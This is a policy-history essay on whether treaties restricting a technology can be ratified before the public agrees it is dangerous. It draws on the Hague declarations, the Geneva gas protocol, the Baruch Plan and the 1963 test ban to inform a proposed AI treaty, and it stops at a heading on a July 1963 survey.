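# Ratifying treaties that restrict a technology before the public agrees it is dangerous

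## How treaties are ratified, and what public consensus means

Since 1899 governments have concluded treaties restricting particular technologies, including gas shells, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Some of these treaties became binding while experts still disputed the danger, or while most citizens had barely heard of it. Others failed to win approval at home after diplomats had signed them. Researchers and campaigners now propose a treaty to limit advanced AI, though experts and the public remain divided over the technology's dangers. To judge whether the older treaties are any guide, a reader needs to know what ratification means, who can stop it, and what people mean when they say a treaty needs public consensus.

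### From negotiation to withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which took effect in 1980, contains most of the international rules on treaties. Negotiators first draft a text and adopt it, which does not by itself bind any state. Normally every participating state must agree to the text, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it.

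Representatives then sign. A signature can bind a state by itself if the treaty provides for that, but treaties that restrict a technology usually require a further step. Until a signatory completes that step, it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signs a ban but can't get it approved at home may stay in this position for decades.

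International law lets each country decide how to approve a treaty at home. Once a government has that approval, it can ratify the treaty, which means telling the other states that it consents to be bound. In practice, it sends a signed document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers, and ratification is complete when the document is deposited. A state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes how a provision applies to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

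A treaty's own terms determine when it enters into force, meaning when it becomes binding. If the treaty doesn't specify this, every negotiating state has to consent first, so drafters nearly always set how many states, or which ones, must consent. A low number lets willing states start without the reluctant ones, which are then not bound. Requiring the consent of named states gives each of them a veto. States began signing the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and Britain deposited its ratification in June 1971, but the treaty did not enter into force until January 1980, after 35 states had joined.

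A state that wants to leave a treaty follows its withdrawal clause. If the treaty has no such clause, the state may leave only when the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies the right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Exit terms also matter for ratification, because a legislator who doubts the danger commits the country to less by voting for a treaty it can later leave.

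### Who has to agree at home

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. It decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies those it approves. The British government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, and can do so repeatedly, but the government does not need a vote in favour. In the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, concludes agreements, and in many fields it needs the European Parliament's consent. If an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, they usually ratify it as well.

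The American rule is harder to satisfy. The president may make a treaty only with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, a process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The president submits the treaty to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can send it to the full Senate or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can stay in committee indefinitely. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which needs the approval of two thirds of those present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block the treaty. If only 90 vote, 60 are enough. Because every state has two senators whatever its population, a large national majority for a treaty does not guarantee 67 votes.

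Senators can attach reservations and understandings to the resolution by simple majority, which is fewer votes than the treaty needs to pass. Opponents who lack the votes to defeat a treaty may therefore still find 51 for a condition that other governments dislike. The president ratifies treaties, although journalists often write that the Senate does. Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview on the U.S. Senate's website that the Senate's consent is necessary but not sufficient, and the president may still decline to ratify.

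Presidents make most American international agreements today by other routes. The legal categories in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), and the vote counts assume full attendance.

| Route | Who approves | Votes needed | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Senate | 67 of 100 | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, by statute | 51 of 100 and 218 of 435 | Yes |
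| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The Senate approved the earlier treaty | No new vote | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone | None | Yes |
| Political commitment | President alone | None | No |

The routes in the last four rows all avoid the two-thirds vote, and lawyers call the middle three executive agreements. For a congressional-executive agreement, Congress usually passes the statute before the talks, giving the president authority within set limits. Less often, it approves a finished text afterwards (Brookings 2020). The table lists a simple majority, but a filibuster can raise the number of votes needed in the Senate to 60 unless Congress has agreed to special rules.

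American courts have not settled whether a president may freely choose between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. They have dismissed challenges as political questions or because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The State Department weighs eight factors in making this choice, including Congress's preference, and observers told the Congressional Research Service that the list leaves it wide discretion. In *Treaties' End*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that nearly every agreement should go through both houses of Congress, and describes the Constitution's treaty procedure as almost unique among countries.

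A political commitment is the quickest and weakest route. The president claims authority to make one without Congress, and a successor can drop it without breaking international law. Congress has, however, required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, binding or not, and in 2022 it extended its reporting rules to non-binding instruments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*.

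### The two-level game

Rules of this kind affect a negotiation long before anyone votes. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described the leader of a government as a player at two tables. The leader bargains with foreign counterparts at the first, which he called Level I, and at the second, Level II, the people whose approval is needed decide whether to accept the deal. Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly than its legal sense, to mean any decision at Level II, even an informal one, as when labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with its creditors.

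A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can conclude a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose a treaty's strictness can range from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Country A's ratifiers accept treaties from 2 to 6, and country B's accept treaties from 5 to 9. A treaty at 7 would pass in B but fail in A, and only treaties from 5 to 6 can pass in both. Events in country A could then change the range its ratifiers accept.

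| What happens in country A | A accepts | B accepts | Both can ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 6 |
| An accident makes ratifiers fear having no treaty | 2 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 8 |
| Instead, an industry lobby turns some legislators against strict limits | 2 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 only |
| The lobby wins over more of them | 2 to 4 | 5 to 9 | Nothing |

Putnam points out that ratifiers compare a treaty with having no treaty, so the less they fear having none, the fewer treaties they will accept. The accident makes them fear it more, so they will accept more treaties. The lobby's first success may help A's negotiator, because B must now settle for 5. American diplomats used a similar domestic constraint in the Panama Canal talks, where the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But if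 the lobby succeeds again, A and B will have no deal that both can accept.

The voting rule alone can have the same result. Suppose 55 of A's 100 legislators would vote for a treaty of strictness 6, but support reaches 67 only when strictness falls to 4. Under a simple majority rule, A's win-set extends to 6 and a deal with B is possible. Under a two-thirds rule, the win-set stops at 4 and the talks fail.

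Negotiators can try to change these limits. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects in return for their votes on the Panama Canal treaty. According to Putnam, such a trade works if it wins over the marginal voter, and its value to the country as a whole hardly matters.

A divided country can be an easier treaty partner than a united one, as an example from Putnam shows. Suppose 45 percent of ratifiers want treaty A and prefer no treaty to B, another 45 percent want B and prefer no treaty to A, and the last 10 percent like B best but prefer A to no treaty. Each treaty then beats "no treaty" by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to either and get it ratified. If instead 90 percent want A and prefer no treaty to B, only A can pass. This result depends on simple majority rule. Under the American two-thirds rule, 55 percent is not enough, and the divided country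 can ratify neither treaty.

### Four things that people call consensus

This model does not include a unified public with one view, and the everyday word "consensus" covers at least four separate conditions.

Consensus can mean agreement among experts that the technology is dangerous. It can also mean public awareness, support or salience. Awareness is the share of the public that has heard of the danger or the treaty. Support is the share that tells pollsters it favours the treaty, which can include people who first heard of it from the poll question. Salience is how much the issue matters to people when they vote or write to their representatives.

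Different measures of consensus can give different results. For example, a treaty might ban a new chemical that nine in ten toxicologists think is dangerous. Perhaps 15 percent of adults have heard of the chemical, 70 percent support the ban when a pollster describes it, and 1 percent would change their vote over it. A journalist could then honestly report either that there is a consensus for the ban or that the public has no opinion.

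Salience is probably the first condition to watch in the vote itself. Putnam points out that not everyone entitled to influence ratification takes part, and that when the burdens or benefits fall on a few, those few have special influence. So when the public is indifferent, the ministries, firms and scientists who do care largely decide the outcome. A ban that hurts no organised group might pass almost unnoticed. The chemical ban above might fail despite its 70 percent if one determined manufacturer stood to lose its business.

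Putnam thinks publicity can make a treaty harder to ratify. It often draws in people who worry less about failing to reach an agreement, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified. He believes this happened with the Panama Canal, and gives it as one reason why most professional diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the country to build public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still did not consent. The Senate fought mainly over the League of Nations in 1919 and over control of the canal in the 1970s. Neither dispute was mainly about limiting a technology, so the two cases only suggest how publicity might affect a treaty that does.

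Research on weapons is closer to the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to control weapons from antiquity onward. It draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who lists advocacy and public opinion as one of eight influences on whether a ban succeeds but calls it "far from decisive". Crootof and another scholar, Sean Watts, both put more weight on how useful the weapon is. But Scharre and Lamberth define success as states actually holding back, and a government can ratify a ban and later break it, so their finding is only indirect evidence about how ratification votes go.

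The test for each treaty is therefore which of the four conditions was missing when a state ratified it or its legislature refused. A treaty that passed when experts agreed but few citizens had heard of it is evidence about the role of public awareness, but not evidence that legislators will act while experts still disagree. For the oldest treaties, the answer is partly guesswork, because regular national opinion polls began only in the 1930s and historians have to infer earlier opinion from petitions, newspapers and parliamentary debates.

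### The treaties that nobody proposed

Another difficulty, which better polling would not solve, is that governments try not to negotiate treaties they expect to lose at home. Putnam observes that expecting rejection can end talks without any vote, and quotes Jimmy Carter's complaint that "many treaties are never considered" because 34 senators can block ratification. If negotiators knew for certain which agreements would be ratified at home, they would never submit a treaty that was going to fail. The recorded defeats are therefore mostly cases where governments misjudged their chances, and there is little record of the treaties they correctly expected to lose.

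Some successes are also missing from the record of ratified treaties. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception among states, but they also cite rivals who restrained themselves by tacit understanding, with no text to ratify.

Studying only signed treaties can be very misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 dangerous technologies appear over a century and the public knows little about them. Governments open talks on ten, sign six treaties and ratify five. A historian who studies the signed treaties finds that five out of six were ratified despite the public's ignorance, and may conclude that this ignorance hardly matters. But only five of the 100 technologies led to a ratified treaty, and for most of the other 95 there is no vote to examine and perhaps no record of why nobody tried to negotiate one.

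## Early bans on new weapons and the failed plan for atomic control, 1899–1946

### Three declarations at The Hague

In 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, invited other governments to a peace conference in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. According to *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986), Russia wanted to stop armaments from growing without reducing existing ones, though many people expected the conference to promote disarmament. Delegates met at The Hague from May to July 1899. Besides longer conventions on arbitration and the laws of war, they adopted three short declarations, each against one kind of weapon.

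Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, thought the reading public knew less about the conference than about almost any other important recent event. He recalls that many delegates treated journalists haughtily, and that most papers withdrew their correspondents once it was clear the conference would not bring disarmament. Holls had been an American delegate and considered the conference a triumph, so he had some reason to blame its poor reputation on ignorance.

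The first declaration banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and a committee at first favoured a permanent ban. Captain William Crozier of the US Army then persuaded the delegates to limit it to five years. He did not want to give up such a weapon before anyone knew what it could do. He argued that crews could barely steer the balloons of 1899 or aim what they dropped, so a bomb might easily kill people who had nothing to do with the battle. But inventors might solve that problem, he said, and an aircraft that could strike the decisive point at the right moment might shorten a battle and save lives.

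Governments gave up little by ratifying these terms. The *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*, published by the Red Cross (ICRC), bound the parties only in wars among themselves. The Dutch government's list of parties, Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, shows 23 ratifications, including those of France, Germany, Russia and Japan. China ratified in November 1904, less than ten months before the ban expired. Britain never signed. The Dutch list shows the United States only as a signatory, although American treaty records include a ratification.

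By the second Hague conference, in 1907, aircraft had improved and the great powers had become more cautious. Delegates renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, but according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. Several governments had accepted the ban in 1899, when military flight was nearly useless, but refused it in 1907, when it looked promising. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force, but it did not bind Germany or France when both sides began bombing towns in the First World War.

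The second declaration, which had no time limit, banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed it. He argued that no navy had a working gas shell, so the conference could not know whether one would be crueller than the weapons it allowed, and that people had once called firearms barbarous too. He also argued that future weapons might be decisive without causing unnecessary suffering, which The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, connects with later defences of gas. Crozier had also reasoned from uncertainty about an undeveloped weapon, but he favoured a short ban, while Mahan wanted none. The United States never joined the gas declaration, and Britain joined only in 1907.

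In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, without using projectiles, and let the wind carry it to the French lines. The next month a member of Parliament asked whether any convention forbade this. The minister who replied conceded that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, though he thought its object was obviously to prevent the spread of gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). Both sides later fired gas shells as well.

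The third declaration banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* gives as examples bullets with incisions and bullets with a jacket that leaves part of the core bare. Crozier objected that designers could get round a ban on particular designs. He proposed banning any bullet crueller than necessary to put a soldier out of action, but Holls records that the conference never voted on his amendment. The United States did not join this declaration either. Lena Trabucco notes in a Hoover Institution essay that many colonial powers read the ban as covering only wars between European nations.

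The ban on expanding bullets fared better than the other two bans. The armies of 1914–18 accused each other of using expanding bullets but mostly issued ordinary jacketed ones, which disabled soldiers well enough. This is consistent with Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on a weapon's military value.

### The Senate and poison gas, 1922 and 1926

By 1918 gas had injured soldiers on a huge scale, and governments knew from experience what it did. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that banned gas in war and restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. The US Senate consented without a dissenting vote. But the treaty needed ratification by all five signatories, and France never ratified it because it objected to the submarine rules, so the gas ban never took effect.

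Diplomats tried again at Geneva in 1925, with a protocol against the use of gas and bacteriological weapons. American delegates had helped to propose it. According to a later account in The Harvard Crimson, the protocol went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1926, the committee reported it favourably six months later, and the full Senate debated it in December.

By then its opponents had organised. General Amos Fries, head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, led them, together with the chemical industry, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, a page in an online exhibition on chemical warfare. EBSCO, a reference publisher, adds the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons. Several of these groups had an obvious stake in the outcome. The Chemical Warfare Service had faced abolition after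 the war and spent the early 1920s campaigning to improve its reputation.

The opponents' best-known argument was that gas was humane. They often said that about 25 percent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, but only 3 percent of gas casualties. British figures in The Trench support the second number. Of 180,983 soldiers officially listed as gassed, at most 6,062 died, or 3.3 percent. But a death rate doesn't count blindness or damaged lungs, and figures for soldiers are a poor guide to the danger for civilians without masks. Billy Mitchell, who had commanded American combat aircraft in the war, told a House committee that gas dropped from aircraft could kill every inhabitant of New York. Experts in 1926 knew far more about gas than Mahan had, but they still disagreed about how terrible it was.

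Other arguments concerned national defence. The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, asked President Coolidge to withdraw his support. *Poison Gas*, a New Zealand newspaper report from late 1926, said the Legion's members argued that the country could never risk going to war with its hands tied. Supporters of stockpiling also argued that no ban would work and that having gas was the best way to deter others from using it.

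The protocol's supporters withdrew it after one day of debate. EBSCO reports that they did so because they were certain of defeat. There was never a vote, so historians cannot know how far short of two thirds the supporters were. The protocol took effect in 1928 without the United States, which did not ratify it until 1975.

*Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that senators blocked the protocol although most people believed gas warfare was immoral and the military doubted its value. No opinion polls from 1926 can confirm what most people believed. A congressman who belonged to the Legion claimed that he could get 90 percent of the members at any post to back the treaty. He was boasting, but the Legion's leaders may not have spoken for its members.

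The Senate had approved a similar ban as recently as 1922. A history published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, gives two explanations for the different outcome in 1926. The delegation to the Washington conference had included a senator, which may have eased approval in 1922, and the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied hard against the protocol in 1926. Both explanations may be true. Many people probably supported the protocol, but the issue mattered more to its opponents.

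### The Baruch Plan

By contrast, practically everyone had heard of the atomic bomb after August 1945, and few people doubted that it was dangerous. Scientists who had helped build it campaigned for "international control", under which an international body would regulate both the weapons and the materials needed to make them. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

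The American proposal grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the drafters thought that inspectors alone could never catch every secret programme. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and carry out all work with military uses. Countries could still run power plants, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless in bombs. Oppenheimer wrongly believed that fuel could be denatured in this way.

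The authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would have handed over its materials and facilities in stages and its bombs at the end. The report set no date for the United States to stop making new bombs.

President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch opened his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had made the plan harsher. Acheson and Lilienthal had relied on openness and cooperation, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whereas Baruch wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. He also left mining and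 refining to private firms. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet raw materials | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them, and a UN committee checks compliance |
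| Punishment | Swift, possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

Each plan required one side to trust the other first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and thorium supplies and the state of its research. Washington knew neither, and the Soviet Union had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under the Gromyko Plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before they could be confident that nobody else was building any.

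### What Americans told pollsters

The polls that Zaidi and Dafoe cite date from before Baruch's speech or after the talks had stalled, so they do not measure support for the plan. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 17 percent favoured control through the UN Security Council, while 67 percent preferred that the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agree never to use atomic bombs in war. The second option resembled the Geneva Protocol and required neither international ownership of uranium mines nor an end to the veto.

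Support for cooperation was also fragile. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, and the public grew more anxious about security. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and opposed international control, may have been the source of the reports. Secrecy made such fears hard to answer. In January 1946 military planners wanted 196 atomic bombs but did not know how many existed, and the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

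### Why the plan never reached the Senate

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved its report in favour of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The next step was action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions amounted to a refusal. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947, the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Governments never agreed on a treaty text, so Truman had nothing to submit to the Senate.

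The Senate may still have influenced the result. Truman had picked Baruch with Congress in mind, and Baruch's changes gave Moscow more reasons to refuse. Republicans were less supportive of international control than Democrats, and the armed forces opposed it. This looks like Putnam's two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. But a softer plan would probably have failed too, because historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version. He had committed to building a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country.

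### Lessons drawn from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The most basic cause was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb Soviet facilities. They think better policymaking would not have removed this conflict, but very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two sides having equal military power.

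Their nine lessons offer more hope of starting a proposal than of completing it. A frightening technology and a recent crisis can turn a radical idea into official policy. Its backers will have different motives, and the support of hard-headed nationalists may be essential but can disappear quickly. Baruch's team wanted only a deal that required few concessions from the United States, and lost interest when Moscow refused. Secrecy gives power to those who hold the information, as it did to Groves. Scientists can shape a plan because they understand the technology, but politicians may dismiss them as naive. Policy emerges from confusion and domestic disputes, and in 1946 the scientists spent much of their energy on a separate fight over civilian control of atomic energy at home. Workable schemes are hard to design, and trying to cooperate carries its own risks.

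Zaidi and Dafoe advise advocates to run publicity campaigns, because leaders respond to large shifts in public opinion. Their evidence only partly supports this advice. Public pressure pushed Truman to endorse international control in 1945, but officials also shaped opinion for their own ends, and elite views mattered more throughout.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and that AI differs from atomic energy in many ways. Their verdict also limits what the case can show about ratification. If Stalin would have refused any plan, we cannot infer from the failure of this one whether American voters or senators would have accepted one.

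Others emphasize different problems. Wu faults American diplomats for relying too much on a technical design and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and wants future agreements to make doing so easier. In the essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei suggests that the goal itself may have been wrong, and that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments later set up a weaker body than the plan had proposed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (1957), which inspects civilian nuclear work but does not own the world's uranium.

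## The nuclear test ban, 1954–1963

A ban on nuclear tests would restrict governments much less than the Baruch Plan would have. They could keep their bombs and factories and would give up only test explosions, many of which other countries could detect from a distance. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, urged President Truman to seek a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before the first one. Truman went ahead with the test, and the public took little notice. In 1963 the Senate consented to a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By then most Americans had heard of the treaty and supported it, though scientists still disagreed about how much harm the tests did.

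### Fallout reaches the public

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, more than double what its designers expected. Radioactive dust, or fallout, spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres and reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The fishermen fell ill, one died within the year, and the Japanese press made their story known abroad. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a pause in testing.

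In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared 61 opinion polls on testing with government records. By his account, the Eisenhower administration at first treated the outcry as a public relations problem. Officials released film of an earlier H-bomb explosion, and Eisenhower announced that the United States would not build bigger bombs. In June 1954, after a study by several departments, he again rejected a test ban.

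A longer-lasting worry was strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. It settled on pastures, passed into cows' milk and ended up in children's bones, because the body handles it much like calcium. Scientists and volunteers in the Baby Tooth Survey collected children's teeth and showed that strontium-90 was building up.

Scientists could measure fallout more easily than they could agree on its effects. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures from 43 countries against testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for building American bombs, and the physicist Edward Teller replied that the doses Americans received were fairly harmless. Teller added that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. In 1958 the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov estimated that even a clean one-megaton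 bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, because it would create radioactive carbon in the air. He assumed that very small doses do some harm and that the world would eventually have 30 billion people. With so many people exposed, a risk too small for any one person to notice could still cause thousands of deaths. The two sides were therefore partly talking about different things, the risk to each person and the total number of deaths.

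The public learned about fallout quickly. In March 1955, 17 percent of Americans could tell Gallup what fallout from an H-bomb was, and by November 1961, 56 percent could. Graham found no larger gain in public knowledge on any nuclear question. But the learning was uneven. In an April 1957 survey, a third of respondents had not heard of radioactive fallout, and only 27 percent could give any facts about it.

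### Stopping alone and stopping together

The figures commonly cited to show American support for a test ban growing as fear of fallout spread, 20 percent in 1954 and 63 percent in 1957, probably come from different poll questions. Gallup asked in 1954 whether the United States should call off its remaining H-bomb tests, and in 1957 whether it should stop testing if every other nation, including Russia, agreed to stop too.

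Graham argues that most of the apparent swings in opinion came from differences between two kinds of poll question. The political scientist Eugene Rosi, whose work on the polls of 1954 to 1958 influenced many later histories, had noticed the two kinds but still described opinion as volatile. Graham separated them and found two fairly steady majorities. On average, 60 percent of Americans wanted testing to continue, and 67 percent supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to end it.

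In a national survey in March 1955, many people supported both continued H-bomb testing and an international agreement to stop it. Asked whether the United States should continue its tests, 80 percent said yes and 15 percent said no. Of the 80 percent, 62 percent, or about 50 percent of the whole public, also said it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. If the 15 percent who already wanted to stop would also have accepted an agreement, as Graham assumes, total support for one was 65 percent. Supporters and opponents of testing could therefore both have accurately cited the survey as evidence of majority support.

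The 1957 figures below come from a list of polls that the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a campaign group, compiled in the 1990s. The rest come from Graham.

| Date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | National | Call off the remaining H-bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | National | Continue H-bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
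| April 1957 | National | Stop if all other nations, including Russia, agree to stop? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Start nuclear tests again this year? | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of the United States testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| April 1962 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 61% yes, 23% no |

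Fear of fallout had little effect on these answers. Across eight state and national polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 percent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to end tests or sign a ban. In April 1957, 52 percent of Americans thought fallout from current tests was a real danger. But in November 1961, 61 percent did not believe there was enough fallout in the air to endanger people then, so many seem to have seen it as a future problem. Distrust of the Soviet Union was much stronger. In Minnesota in 1957, 87 percent said that if the United States stopped testing, it could not count on Russia to do the same.

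Testing was also a minor issue for most voters. In four polls in 1959, between 1 and 3 percent of Americans named it the country's most important problem. Even in November 1956, just after the presidential candidates had argued about it during the campaign, only 17 percent of Minnesotans called it a major election issue.

In the 1956 presidential campaign, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed an end to large H-bomb tests. Eisenhower, whose State Department had confidential polls on the subject, attacked the idea as a one-sided halt without inspection. Graham thinks Stevenson picked the unpopular, one-sided version of a popular policy. This may be a little unfair, because pollsters that October described his plan as assuming that Russia and Britain would also stop. Voters may have heard more of Eisenhower's description. Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about testing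 during the campaign and for six months afterwards, but at other times party made little difference to people's answers.

### The moratorium, 1958–61

After winning the election, Eisenhower gradually came to support a negotiated ban. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, an essay for the treaty's fortieth anniversary, credits public protest. It quotes Eisenhower's complaint that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is." Graham agrees that public opinion mattered but also finds other causes. In 1957 the AEC showed that it could test underground, so ending atmospheric tests would hinder the weapons programme less. Strauss left the AEC in 1958, and a new committee of presidential science advisers supported a ban. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had become worried about opinion abroad. Fallout may therefore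 have influenced American policy partly through foreign governments and publics, which American polls do not measure.

In the summer of 1958 Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land, which they thought would detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 31 October the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a permanent ban, and all three soon stopped testing. Although the British public favoured a ban, British governments had quietly resisted one until then because they wanted to finish testing their own hydrogen bomb.

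The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that these tests would be much harder to verify than the Geneva experts had said. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government objected that such visits were intrusive. Senator Albert Gore Sr. had already suggested in 1958 that a ban cover tests in the atmosphere but not those underground, which would avoid the problem.

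Americans seemed to get used to the pause. The Minnesota poll of March 1960, in which 51 percent opposed new tests, is the only one Graham found between 1945 and 1963 in which a majority opposed American testing in the atmosphere. Graham does not think people simply supported whatever the government was doing, although they had approved of testing while the government tested. He argues that most people knew about the issue, but well-informed people can also defer to a president. His better evidence is that majorities in polls again supported testing by the summer of 1961, while the United States was still observing the moratorium.

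At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, then carried out 50 in the atmosphere in 60 days. One of them, at 50 megatons, remains the largest man-made explosion. Kennedy ordered underground tests almost immediately but waited until spring 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere. In November 1961 more Americans opposed resuming atmospheric tests than supported it, but by the following March at least 60 percent were in favour. In Graham's view, the moratorium had been politically weak from the start because the public wanted a binding agreement and had only an informal promise.

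### Cuba and the talks in Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war. In two surveys taken around that time, 59 percent and then 43 percent of Americans named Cuba or the chance of war as the country's greatest problem. Graham sees little sign that the crisis changed Americans' views on a test ban, which most had already favoured for years. But it made both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more willing to negotiate.

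Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He had helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned against testing. According to the History News Network essay, Kennedy asked him in November 1962 to assure Khrushchev that the president really wanted a treaty. The following spring, Cousins persuaded Kennedy to offer the Soviet Union a new approach and wrote part of the resulting speech. Kennedy gave it at American University in June 1963 and used it to announce new talks in Moscow.

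By then officials had almost given up on a comprehensive ban, which would have included underground tests. The Soviet government would not accept the inspections that Washington wanted, and many members of Congress opposed such a ban. In 1962 American negotiators had proposed a draft that allowed underground tests, and the final treaty was close to it. The three governments initialled the text in July 1963 and signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

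### The Harris survey of July 1963

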